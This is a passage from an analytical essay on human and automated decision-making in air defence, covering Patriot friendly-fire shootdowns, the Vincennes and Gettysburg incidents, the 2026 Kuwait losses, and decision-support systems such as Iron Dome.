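The percentage of Patriot engagements that involve friendly aircraft also depends on how many of those aircraft are flying and how many missiles the enemy fires. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. Even if each sortie had only a 1 in 20,000 chance of drawing a Patriot shot, crews would fire at about two friendly aircraft, which would make up 18 per cent of engagements. If Iraq had fired 1,000 missiles and everything else had stayed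 the same, the share would have been 0.2 per cent. The coalition would still have lost two aircraft, but Patriot would have protected it against far more missiles.

This is the main reason automatic mode was right for Safeguard but wrong for Iraq. The Defense Science Board similarly called Patriot's largely automatic operation a poor match for the conditions, though necessary against heavy missile attacks.

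### Trust, training and boredom

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked in an email how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The Army Research Laboratory, where Hawley worked, then studied the accidents at Vane's request. Hawley concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared its crews to supervise it, and had not accepted that supervising an automatic system is a different job from operating a manual one.

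The Army had told crews to trust Patriot without question. The British board also found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. It described the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, but their training had covered generic threats rather than those specific to Iraq, and had not taught them how to spot a false alarm. The Army's inquiry criticised the training for relying on "rote drills". Hawley argues that an automatic system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever the official rules require, because the crew cannot tell when to intervene.

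About 60 Patriot batteries fought 11 engagements between them in 30 days of war, a rate at which the average battery would wait more than five months for one. People are bad at watching a screen closely when almost nothing happens on it. When something does happen, they take longer to work out what is going on than if they had been running the system themselves. They also lose the skills they would need to take over. Hawley therefore argues that automation does not reduce the need for expertise, contrary to common belief, because operators have to know both how the system reaches its conclusions and how to do the job without it. Bode and Watts reach a similar conclusion about air defences in general, and experiments on automation bias have examined the same problem.

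Hawley had warned about these problems since 1992, and one of the Army's lead investigators told him that his old paper had predicted everything that happened. The Defense Science Board, however, put more weight on equipment. It found that Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that Patriot batteries had too little contact with the rest of the air defence network. A working IFF set would have saved the Tornado however badly the Army had trained the crew. The F/A-18 shootdown is better evidence for Hawley, because the person who gave the fatal order did not have the system's mode in mind.

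### What the Army changed

The Army stopped assuming that the Patriot system is always right. It added checks to the chain of people who decide whether to fire, included incidents like those of 2003 in its training, and taught operators how to query the computer's classification of a track. The Defense Science Board also wanted new software and displays that would give operators more control, and safe corridors for returning aircraft.

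Hawley wrote in 2017 that these changes had helped but left much of the problem unsolved. The Army had not made training substantially longer, and its personnel system still moved soldiers to other jobs before they became experts. In tests of new Patriot software, crews kept making the same kinds of mistakes, especially when events departed from the script. More time in simulators would help only partly, because it is hard to rehearse the extreme situations in which human intervention matters most.

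The Defense Science Board wanted more oversight by operators, but Hawley considers it unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automatic system reliably. He also does not think such systems are good enough to run unsupervised. He calls this situation the "dangerous middle ground" of automation, a phrase he borrows, and expects air defences to stay there for the foreseeable future. The best he can recommend is that armies let crews learn from experience when to trust the system, train them on hard cases, and test prototypes with real operators early enough for designers to make changes.

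### Was there enough time?

A minute would probably have been enough to save the Tornado if the crew had been better prepared. With a direct link to headquarters, they could have asked whether a friendly aircraft was returning along that path. The board also thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Waiting would have been dangerous if the target had really been a missile, but narrower criteria for classifying missiles would have reduced the risk of a false alarm without delaying the crew.

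The F/A-18 case left less time to decide, and the official summary stressed that the command centre had to act quickly. But the director was mistaken about the firing mode, which he could have checked hours earlier. In semi-automatic mode, the same order would have readied the launchers without firing them. That might not have saved White, because the battery's crew believed the missile was real and could have authorised the shot anyway. They would have had a better chance of avoiding the mistake if someone had taught them that interference can produce a convincing false track.

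In both cases, the crews were therefore limited more by their preparation than by the time available, but the fear of being too slow had shaped that preparation. The Army trained its crews for attacks that would leave no time for questions, and in Iraq they applied the same habits to a track they had a minute to assess.

### Patriot crews in Ukraine and the Gulf

Ukrainian crews have since faced attacks that leave much less time. An operator named Dmytro, whose crew shot down a Russian Kinzhal missile over Kyiv in May 2023, describes the work in hromadske's *10 seconds to destroy a missile*. After an alert, the crew has no more than 10 seconds to get ready to engage. Sometimes they launch as soon as the system locks on, with "maybe one second to think". Dmytro relied on movements he had drilled until they were automatic, and needed about a year of combat shifts to feel confident. Later upgrades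 detected ballistic missiles earlier and gave crews a few more seconds. The brigade's commander recalled in an interview reported by Babel that on 16 May 2023, 16 ballistic targets approached almost at once from several directions, most of them aimed at the Patriot battery.

Crews have little time in such attacks, yet Ukrainian crews reportedly use less automation than others. They stay at their posts and control engagements manually, according to Kyiv Post, relaying an article in The Times. Against newer Russian missiles that change course to hide their targets, they often switch off automatic targeting and wait until the last possible moment. This is compatible with Dmytro's one second if the crew mainly decides when to fire and how many interceptors to use. Ukraine has closed its airspace to airliners, so its operators also have fewer harmless aircraft to rule out. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian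 Air Force* reported that by April 2026 some crews were firing one interceptor at a ballistic missile, where they had once fired two to four.

American crews had about two minutes to respond when Iran attacked Al Udeid air base in Qatar in June 2025, according to Charter97. 256 Today's *Defending Iranian missile attack ‘largest single Patriot engagement in US military history’* reported that the oldest soldier there was 28 and the youngest, 21, had served for less than two years. The crews knew that an attack was likely and did not have to stay alert through months of quiet, although Hawley might have worried about their inexperience. The 2026 war with Iran brought frequent attacks, and Aviation Week quotes a description of soldiers going into a "high-vigilance, high-focus mode" once they accept that they are targets.

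Reports from that war describe very different degrees of human involvement. David Shank, a retired American Patriot commander, explained in TWZ's *Retired Patriot Battalion Commander On The Challenges Of Defeating Iran’s Barrages* that a human decision-maker directs a lower-level unit to engage a specific target. But analysts in Kyiv Post's summary said Gulf crews often left their systems in automatic mode while they took cover. A Ukrainian officer in the same article complained that Gulf defences had fired as many as eight Patriot interceptors, each costing more than $3 million, at one target.

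The report that crews took cover is second-hand and does not show how common the practice was. If it is accurate, those crews could not have stopped a mistaken shot however much time they had, because they had left the console for safety. In that case, a better-protected control station would do more to keep them supervising than a few extra seconds of warning.

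## Aircraft shot down in error by human decision: 1988, 2024 and 2026

A person at the console prevents mistakes only if they weigh the evidence before firing. In 1988 and again in 2024, the captain of an American cruiser ordered a missile launch at an aircraft that posed no threat, although better information was available from other people or instruments. A Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have made a similar mistake in March 2026, but the evidence is much weaker.

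Both cruisers had the Aegis combat system, which links a powerful radar, computers that track many objects at once, the crew's displays and the ship's missiles. Aegis measures an object's position and movement, but the crew has to work out what the object is. In 1988, the radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, an Airbus on a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) presents the inquiry and his superiors' comments. The ship's data tapes survived, so analysts could compare what Aegis recorded with what the crew remembered.

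The crew had reasons to expect an attack. After the Stark disaster the year before, American captains in the Gulf received new rules stressing that they did not have to wait to be shot at. Intelligence officers had warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July weekend. Iran had also just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. That morning Iranian gunboats fired at the Vincennes's helicopter, and the cruiser was exchanging fire with them when the airliner took off.

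| Minutes after take-off (approximate) | Distance from the ship | Altitude recorded by Aegis | What happened on the ship |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87 km | – | The radar detects the aircraft and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 3 | 63 km | 6,160 ft | An operator reports a military identification code and a possible F-14; one of the ship's two main guns jams |
| 4 | 54 km | 7,000 ft | The ship tells the regional commander that it will fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turns away |
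| 5 | 37 km | 10,000 ft | The captain, Will Rogers, holds fire |
| 6 | 30 km | 11,230 ft | Soon afterwards, an operator begins to report that the aircraft is descending |
| 7 | 19 km | 12,950 ft | Rogers has turned the firing key and the first missile launches |

The missiles hit the Airbus 15 km from the ship, at 13,500 feet. Aegis had recorded a steady climb and a single identification code in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use. The crew, however, reported that an F-14 had answered in Mode II, which only military aircraft use, and was now diving towards them and gaining speed. After the shootdown, the crew reported that the target had been descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots, but Aegis had recorded it at almost 13,000 feet and 385 knots at launch. The wreckage fell through 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the first missile hit the aircraft.

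The Mode II error probably arose because the operator's panel for checking identification codes read replies only from a chosen distance. He selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the aircraft, but the panel kept reading replies from around the airfield. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the panel could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Aegis itself never attached a Mode II code to the track.

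According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, a sailor also checked the airline schedule but didn't find the flight, partly because the room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones and the flight was late. It had left 27 minutes behind schedule.

Nobody has found an equipment fault to explain the reported dive. Most of the reports came from the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who passed track data to the commanders over a voice circuit. His own screen showed the altitude rising. Fogarty consulted a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person convinced of what is happening rejects data that do not fit and misperceives other data as fitting. The coordinator was sure that an F-14 was attacking and feared that the gunboats would distract his superiors, so he used every gap on the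 circuit to warn them and was shouting by the end.

Fogarty also offered a simpler explanation, that the coordinator may have read out only the distance or confused it with the altitude. A correct distance reading of "eleven, ten, nine" nautical miles would sound like an alarming descent if heard as thousands of feet. This would explain the wrong numbers, but expectation may still be why nobody questioned them.

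### What the captain could have checked

Fogarty estimated that Rogers had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between first hearing of the aircraft and deciding to fire. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, judged that Rogers really had less than a minute to decide, as the aircraft came within 10 nautical miles.

Either interval was long enough to check the altitude. The large screens in front of Rogers could not display it, but the console of his air defence adviser, who sat next to him, could. The adviser passed on the report of a dive without looking. Crist wrote that a quick glance would have shown the aircraft climbing. Comparing two altitude readings would have been a better check. The coordinator was reporting a loss of 1,000 feet per mile. At that rate, the aircraft should have lost about 2,000 feet in the roughly 19 seconds it took to fly from 26 to 22 km away, but Aegis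 recorded a gain of 370 feet.

Rogers could also have asked the crew of the frigate Sides, which was about 33 km away and had come under his command three minutes before the launch. Operators on the Sides had read the civilian code and thought the aircraft was a routine passenger flight. The frigate's captain had judged it no threat, partly because it gave off no fighter radar signals and because F-14s were poorly suited to attacking ships. That judgement was easier to make on the Sides because the aircraft was not flying towards it.

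On the Vincennes, an officer who saw the aircraft's altitude slowly rising jumped up and called out that it might be commercial. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge the warning. He had taken some doubts seriously, holding fire at 37 km because the ship had detected no radar signals from the supposed fighter. But he was mostly watching the gunboats, which he considered the more immediate danger, and he routinely relied on his operators rather than reading a console himself.

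Fogarty's superiors disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the report of a dive may have been pivotal, and censured the adviser. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that altitude would have been decisive, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked. The Secretary of Defense sided with Crowe and withdrew the censure. Fogarty had concluded that Rogers acted prudently given what he was told, but might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis alone.

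Without the dive and the Mode II code, little remained to distinguish the target from an airliner, although Crowe is right that a climbing aircraft can still attack. The remaining evidence was that it came from a shared airfield, was flying towards the ship and did not answer the radio. The airline pilot was probably too busy during the climb to monitor the emergency frequency. Even if he heard the warnings, they did not make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing. Fogarty wanted future warnings to include the aircraft's identification code, which a pilot would recognise at once.

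TIME's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reports that before the findings leaked, Navy leaders had feared Aegis would be blamed. The Navy had an interest in defending an expensive system. It was also investigating its own officers, so its judgement that nobody was culpable deserves some caution. The tapes are stronger evidence, and analysts could check them against testimony from the crew of the Sides.

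### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The Vincennes crew misreported good data. On the cruiser Gettysburg, the data were poor as well, and the crew did not know it. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the ship was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea when it shot down one American F/A-18 Super Hornet and narrowly missed another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* draw on the Navy's 152-page investigation, which gives roughly this sequence:

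1. The carrier launched its first strikes on Houthi targets in Yemen at around 5 pm. Link 16, the data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, then failed for about three hours.
2. The Houthis retaliated with drones and missiles sooner than the Americans expected. Commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to air defence, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, so much that he called his superiors to object.
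3. Aircraft began to return to the carrier, and some radio messages went unacknowledged. Observers on the Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had landed.
4. The Gettysburg reduced its radar coverage while its own helicopter landed, and restored it only shortly before the engagements.
5. The crew labelled two approaching Super Hornets "unknown" and then took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.
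6. At 11.25 pm the ship fired at the first jet, and about a minute later at the second. It also targeted a third but did not fire.

The first crew saw the missile launch and assumed it was aimed at a drone, until it turned towards them. They ejected about three seconds before it hit, according to The Aviationist's *Let's Examine the Pilots' Accounts Emerged After the Friendly Fire Incident* (2024). The second crew accelerated, and a second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them. All four aviators survived.

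Hodges had little time if the threat was real. In the aircrew's accounts, the jets were 20 miles from the carrier when the Gettysburg fired, and the cruiser was trailing the carrier by 10 miles. If the cruiser lay close to the jets' approach path, they were about 10 miles from it. A cruise missile flying at 300 metres per second covers 10 nautical miles in about a minute, and the interceptor needs part of that minute. The danger of attack was real, as the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones around that time, according to a US official cited in The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*.

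But most of the information Hodges needed had been available for hours or weeks. The ship's IFF equipment had repeatedly displayed out-of-date replies or failed to match replies to tracks. The sailors on duty did not know it was faulty that night, because reports of the failures had not gone up the chain of command properly. A radar aircraft overhead was also having trouble with its radar. The investigators wrote of "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

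The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of the carrier group's air defence, but it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and took no part in planning that day's strikes. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training among the causes, along with a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that nobody on the cruiser challenged the captain's understanding of the situation firmly enough.

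At 11.25 the strike group's lawyer, who was on the carrier, saw the mistake after noticing friendly symbols on what the crew had called a missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The investigators found that people ignored or failed to hear other calls to stop. The battle watch captain, the officer who should have intervened, did not order anyone to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes, far longer than any of these people had needed to start shooting.

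The investigators were harsher on Hodges than Fogarty had been on Rogers. They concluded that the decision to shoot was "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available to him, and that others at several levels could have prevented it. They wrote that Hodges had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him understand it again. The Navy removed him from command in January 2025. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, acknowledged that he had failed to assess the combined risk of poor equipment and an unpractised strike group.

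### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, 2026

On the morning of 2 March 2026, the third day of the American war with Iran, three US Air Force F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the loss to a mistake by Kuwaiti air defences during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. It did not specify whether the shots came from the ground or the air. CENTCOM promised more information when it became available, but neither government appears to have published investigation findings by early December 2026.

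Many readers took "air defences" to mean missile batteries. New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) reported a general consensus that a Patriot missile was responsible, and treated the loss as a warning about handing decisions to machines. The article mentioned a rival report that blamed a fighter, but said the lesson about software was much the same.

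The rival report, from the Wall Street Journal, was that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 pilot had fired three missiles at the American jets, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot Who Downed $100 Million Worth of U.S* (2026). The Journal cited three sources familiar with the first findings, but Reuters could not confirm their account, as Zougla's *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ* noted. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* also cited people familiar with the case, who said ground fire was no longer the leading theory. They may have been the Journal's sources, so the two reports do not necessarily confirm each other.

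The physical evidence suggests, though not conclusively, that a fighter shot down the F-15Es. Videos appear to show one falling with its tail on fire and both vertical fins missing. A former Air Force pilot told the magazine that the survival of all six crew suggested a shot from behind with a small heat-seeking missile. A Patriot interceptor is much larger, and a crew hit by one is less likely to escape.

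The Iranian account came later and deserves less weight. In June, three men whom Iranian state television presented as pilots said they had bombed an American camp in Kuwait from two old F-5 jets, flying below 50 feet to avoid detection. They said the raid so confused the Kuwaitis that a Kuwaiti fighter shot down the F-15s. Binnie (2026) reported the claim in *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* and noted that the single-fighter story was still uncorroborated. The claim is compatible with CENTCOM's mention of Iranian aircraft, but the men dated their raid to the second day of the war, and the F-15s fell on the morning of the third day, Kuwait time. The men also had an obvious reason to take credit, and by June they could have taken the detail about the Kuwaiti fighter from the press.

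If the anonymous reports are right, a person made this decision too. The former pilot said the normal procedure for an aircraft beyond visual range is to send an IFF query first and, if no friendly reply comes back, fly closer to look. Even an aircraft with its transponder switched off is not a legitimate target unless it does something hostile. It is not known whether the F-15s had their transponders on, or what the Kuwaiti pilot saw or heard from ground controllers.

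The US lost another jet in similarly unclear circumstances on 4 December 2026, when an F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz. According to CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz*, CENTCOM's preliminary finding was "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", a phrase the Pentagon now uses instead of "friendly fire". Slayton (2026) wrote in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* that it was unclear whether anything had hit the jet. The main hypothesis is that the other aircraft was trying to intercept an Iranian missile, according to a New York Times report cited in RMF24's *Pentagon ujawnił przyczyny katastrofy F-16*.

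### How expectation affects identification

Expecting an attack is not a mistake in itself. A crew that has good reason to expect missiles should need less evidence before it believes in one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, makes this precise:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if hostile ÷ chance of the evidence if harmless)

Suppose a captain thinks an aircraft is as likely to be hostile as harmless, and an operator then reports that it is diving. If the operator would report a dive for 90 per cent of attackers and 10 per cent of airliners, the captain should now be 90 per cent sure that the aircraft is hostile. But an operator who is already convinced that it is hostile might report a dive 90 per cent of the time in either case. That report would sound the same over a voice circuit, but it would give the captain no reason to move from 50 per cent.

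The captain therefore risks counting the same expectation twice, first in the captain's own estimate and again in a report mistaken for independent evidence. This may well have happened on the Vincennes. Three other crew members supported the report of a dive, but Crowe noted that they may not have reached that conclusion independently. The agreement between the two Patriot batteries in 2003 was unreliable for a similar reason.

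The same formula applies to a missing IFF reply, which is good evidence that an aircraft is not friendly if IFF is working. When IFF is broken, a friendly jet is about as likely as a missile to seem silent, so a missing reply is almost no evidence. The Gettysburg's crew could not correct for this because they did not know about the fault. Fine Day Radio's *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reports that the investigators faulted the sailors for relying too much on technology, which is close to automation bias. The Vincennes's officers made nearly the opposite mistake by trusting their colleagues over the console.

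Experience can also mislead a crew about how likely an aircraft is to be military. In the month before the Vincennes fired, American ships in the Gulf issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. A sailor might reasonably have concluded that an aircraft worth challenging was almost always military, but crews had picked those aircraft because they looked threatening. More than 1,000 commercial flights passed through the area each week, and ten civilian flights were due to leave Bandar Abbas on the day of the shootdown.

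Recent attacks also change what people expect. Fogarty listed the attack on the Stark among the pressures on Rogers. In the 2024 case, the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. In Kuwait, an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers the day before the F-15s were shot down, and one of the Journal's sources described the Kuwaiti forces as on edge. Without an account from the pilot who fired, it is only a guess that this affected the decision.

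### What a slower decision would have changed

Waiting before firing would have helped most in Kuwait, if the reports about the fighter are correct. A pilot behind three F-15Es that were not attacking him could have flown closer to identify them. The former pilot considers the F-15E hard to mistake for an Iranian aircraft. The fighter pilot also launched three times, so he had two chances to reconsider after the first launch.

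On the Vincennes, waiting carried more risk. At 385 knots, the aircraft would have needed another 75 seconds to come within 2 nautical miles, the distance from which an F-14 could have dropped unguided bombs. But the crew also had to consider guided missiles with a range of up to 13 nautical miles, and the aircraft was already closer than that when Rogers fired. He could not be sure he had another minute, but he did have the few seconds it takes to read an altitude.

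If the target had been a real missile, waiting a minute might have let it hit the Gettysburg. The second shot is harder to defend, because by then the crews of the remaining jets were making mayday calls. Someone who heard them and had the authority to stop the ship from firing might have prevented it. The least risky time to delay would have been earlier in the evening, when the Gettysburg's crew could have asked the carrier which aircraft were still in the air.

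### What more automation would have changed

Whether automation would have prevented the Vincennes shootdown depends on which step the Navy had automated. Showing the aircraft's altitude and its trend on the large screen would probably have prevented the false report that it was diving, and both Fogarty and Crowe recommended changes of this kind. Letting the computer decide when to fire might have been worse. If it had followed the ship's announced plan to fire at 37 km unless the aircraft turned away, it would have destroyed the airliner about a minute and a half sooner. Rogers's hesitation gave the crew that extra time, though they did not use it well. A computer that fired only at aircraft with a military code or a descending path would not have fired on the airliner, but it would also have let through an attacker that imitated one.

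An automatic decision aboard the Gettysburg would have relied on the same faulty IFF and gaps in Link 16. More useful automation would have warned the crew that IFF was failing, or blocked a launch until someone confirmed where the friendly aircraft were. The Navy later found that the IFF software problem affected other ships as well as cruisers, and by December 2025 it had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

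In Kuwait, a lock that stopped a fighter from firing at any aircraft with a friendly IFF reply could have saved all three jets, but only if their transponders were on and the Kuwaiti equipment could read the codes. If a Patriot battery shot the jets down instead, New Lines Magazine's concern about automation would be more plausible, but investigators would still have to find out whether the battery was in automatic mode or a person had approved the shots.

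## Air defence systems that recommend while a person decides

A display showing the Vincennes's captain whether the airliner was climbing, or an alarm to alert the Gettysburg's crew that their IFF was failing, would have left the decision to fire with a person. People who answer the speed argument by saying that AI mainly supports human decisions mean this kind of help. In their view, crews often run out of time because of the work before the decision, such as finding the right track, working out where it is going and choosing a weapon. If a computer does that work faster, the crew has more time to judge whether to fire.

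*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) presents this as continuing a long trend. Bombardiers in the Second World War used a mechanical sight to calculate when to release a bomb. By the late 1990s, a crew only had to enter the target's coordinates into a guided bomb. People still chose the targets as machines took over the calculations. Kahn expects AI to take over more of the technical detail, so that people can concentrate on questions such as whether an attack is lawful.

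Systems that recommend actions can greatly reduce the number of staff needed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that 20 people using Maven, an American targeting system, performed about as well as a targeting cell that needed more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But Maven helps to plan attacks, and an attacker can usually choose when to strike, while a defender has to respond when the missile comes.

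Automation can still give a defending crew much more time to decide. Suppose the crew has 30 seconds, and spends 8 of them finding the most dangerous track, 10 estimating where it will land and 7 choosing a launcher. That leaves 5 seconds to decide whether to fire. If a computer does the same work in 2 seconds, the crew has 28. The computer can also discard tracks that need no decision, which may save even more time when many arrive together. A Naval Postgraduate School thesis by Jones, Kress and colleagues gives this kind of overload as the reason the military needs automated aids for managing battles.

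### Iron Dome

Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down short-range rockets, is probably the best-known air defence system that recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person. According to CSIS's *Iron Dome (Israel)*, a battery has a radar, a battle management computer and three or four launchers, each holding up to 20 interceptors.

The computer's most useful job is to predict where each rocket will land. An unguided rocket follows a predictable curve once its motor has burnt out, so the computer can work out the rest of the flight from the rocket's position and velocity. Ignoring air resistance, a rocket at height *h* that is climbing at speed *v* will reach the ground after:

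time to impact = (*v* + √(*v*² + 2*gh*)) ÷ *g*

Here *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Multiplying the time by the rocket's horizontal speed gives the distance left to travel. A rocket that is 1,000 metres up, climbing at 150 metres per second and moving forwards at 200, has about 36 seconds left and will land about 7.2 km further on. If the radar overestimates both speeds by 1 per cent, the predicted landing point moves by about 125 metres. That is accurate enough to predict whether the rocket will hit a town or open desert, but not which street it will hit. The real computer must also allow for air resistance, and it can correct its prediction as the radar supplies new measurements.

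Iron Dome's computer marks in red any rocket heading for a protected area, according to Defense Update's *Iron Dome Battle management Demonstrated*. Within a few seconds, it compares more than 800 ways of intercepting each one, using different combinations of interceptor, launcher and firing unit. It rules out those that break restrictions such as no-fire zones, and takes account of friendly aircraft nearby. Then it suggests the best option to the operator.

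In a test in July 2010, the system intercepted the rockets that threatened protected areas and let those heading for open fields fall, according to Army Technology. This sorting saves interceptors as well as time. CEPA, an American think tank, reports that militants launched as many as 130 rockets in a single attack in May 2021. A battery with 60 to 80 interceptors could not fire one at each. If only 40 threatened a town, it could fire at all of those and have some interceptors left.

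The time the operator has is harder to establish. The only specific figure comes from Artificial Weapons, an unsigned website, which says that rockets from Gaza take 15 to 40 seconds to reach Israeli communities and that the system has three to five seconds to decide. The flight times are plausible for nearby towns. Ignoring air resistance and motor burn time, a rocket launched at 45 degrees takes about 20 seconds to travel 2 km, 45 seconds to travel 10 km and 90 seconds to travel 40 km. The website calls the short window a physical constraint, but based on these times, it seems to apply mainly to towns close to the launch site.

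Two Israeli publications describe the operator's role differently. Israel Today reports that soldiers always make the final decision and press the firing switch, while Israel Defense writes that "the lion's share of the interception process is automatic". They can both be right if the computer does everything up to the last step, as in semi-automatic mode. Neither explains whether crews keep approving each shot during the heaviest barrages. An operator named Elisha told Israel Today that crews decide "in a flash" which rockets to shoot down, to avoid wasting interceptors on those that will miss, but the computer has already done most of that sorting. The operator probably makes a last check for anything missing from the computer's data, and some choices about ammunition. Israel Defense reports that operators sometimes launch more than one interceptor at the same rocket.

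Automation also extends above the individual battery. All Israel News' *Understanding the interception failures in Arad & Dimona*, which covers the 2026 war with Iran, reports that the choice between Israel's interceptor systems is largely automatic, under a policy the air force sets in advance. Manara Magazine (2026) cites research suggesting that Israel has also built automated and semi-automated decision support into its longer-range defences, Arrow and David's Sling.

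An Iron Dome operator who approves nearly every recommendation may be acting sensibly. A mistaken shot usually wastes only ammunition, as with a ship's gun firing at missiles, while failing to intercept a dangerous rocket can kill people. The same habit would be much more dangerous in a system that also fires at crewed aircraft.

### Tools for drones and ballistic missiles

Drones are harder to sort than rockets because they can turn, so a drone's present course does not show where it will land. But drones are slower. One flying at 50 metres per second needs 100 seconds to cover 5 km, which gives an operator time to look at it through a camera. Checking each drone this way becomes difficult when dozens arrive together.

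Epirus makes weapons that disable drones with directed energy rather than interceptors. At a conference in September 2026, its chief technology officer, Michael Hiatt, said that soldiers worry less about the cost of each shot than about running out of scarce interceptors, according to Barrett in Military Times. Hiatt wants people to start in the loop and move out of it as they come to trust the system. Epirus has a commercial interest in that outcome, but there is less reason for a person to approve each shot if shots are cheap and do little damage to anything but the target. A mistaken shot could still bring down a friendly drone.

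The Pentagon is asking for software that could work with or without a person's approval. In a solicitation due on 24 September 2026, its Defense Innovation Unit sought a tool to combine radar, satellite images, live video and intelligence reports into one picture of space and missile threats, according to Military Times. Existing tools have difficulty telling apart objects that fly close together. The new tool should display results within five seconds of receiving data, preferably within two, and attach a confidence score to each alert.

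These five seconds of computing time reduce the time left for a person. A crew that would have 20 seconds with instant results will have 15 with the slowest acceptable software and 18 with the preferred version. The alerts must also suit an analyst in the loop, a person on the loop, or an automated process, so the same alert can go to an operator's screen or straight to another machine. When officials call such software decision support, they are describing how they plan to use it, and a commander might change that use during an attack without replacing any of the software.

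Defence companies are also partnering with AI firms. Northrop Grumman announced in July 2026 that it would work with Camgian on air and missile defence, and BAE has a similar partnership with Scale AI. Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, would need to sort far more tracks.

The JAPCC, a NATO-affiliated research centre, warns against judging military AI by speed alone, because acting at the right moment may matter more than deciding quickly. The Ukrainian Patriot crews who wait until the last possible moment to fire at manoeuvring missiles already work this way, and faster software helps them by letting them wait longer.

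### Twenty tracks in one minute

A saturation attack makes it much harder for people to keep control of each shot. If one operator has 60 seconds to judge 20 tracks, each track gets three seconds, or less if switching between tracks takes time. Three seconds may be just enough for a simple yes or no. Drivers needed no more than 3.5 seconds on average to accept or reject an automated car's suggestion, according to *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain* (2025). But a driver can see the road, while an air defence operator often has to gather evidence about each object from a screen.

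Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan (2025), in *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams*, measured how long people take to classify objects on a simulated radar screen. Participants clicked on objects to see details such as speed, altitude and identification response, then followed a set of rules to label each one hostile or not. Each object took them between 9 and 15 seconds on average. Trained operators would probably be quicker, but they would have to be several times quicker to judge 20 objects in a minute.

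The researchers gave people 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects in two minutes and analysed results from the 18 who completed enough of the task. Someone who followed the rules correctly would identify 87 per cent of hostile objects and mislabel 4.6 per cent of harmless ones. When people ran out of time, the computer labelled the remaining objects at random. The results roughly matched a model in which a person judges ten objects by correctly following the rules and the computer labels the rest at random. With 15 objects, the model predicts that about 75 per cent of the hostile ones will be identified and about 20 per cent of the harmless ones will be mislabelled.

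The firing mode determines what happens to tracks the operator has no time to judge. An operator who needs 12 seconds for each track can judge only five of 20 tracks in a minute. In semi-automatic mode, the system will not fire at the other 15, even if all of them are missiles, while in automatic mode it will fire at every one that meets its criteria, even if some are friendly aircraft.

Hill and Gerras add that delays accumulate. Suppose a new track arrives every 4 seconds and the operator spends 6 seconds on each. After a minute, 15 tracks have arrived and the operator has dealt with 10. The newest track waits about 30 seconds, by which time the data behind the recommendation may be out of date. The delay grows for as long as the attack continues at that rate.

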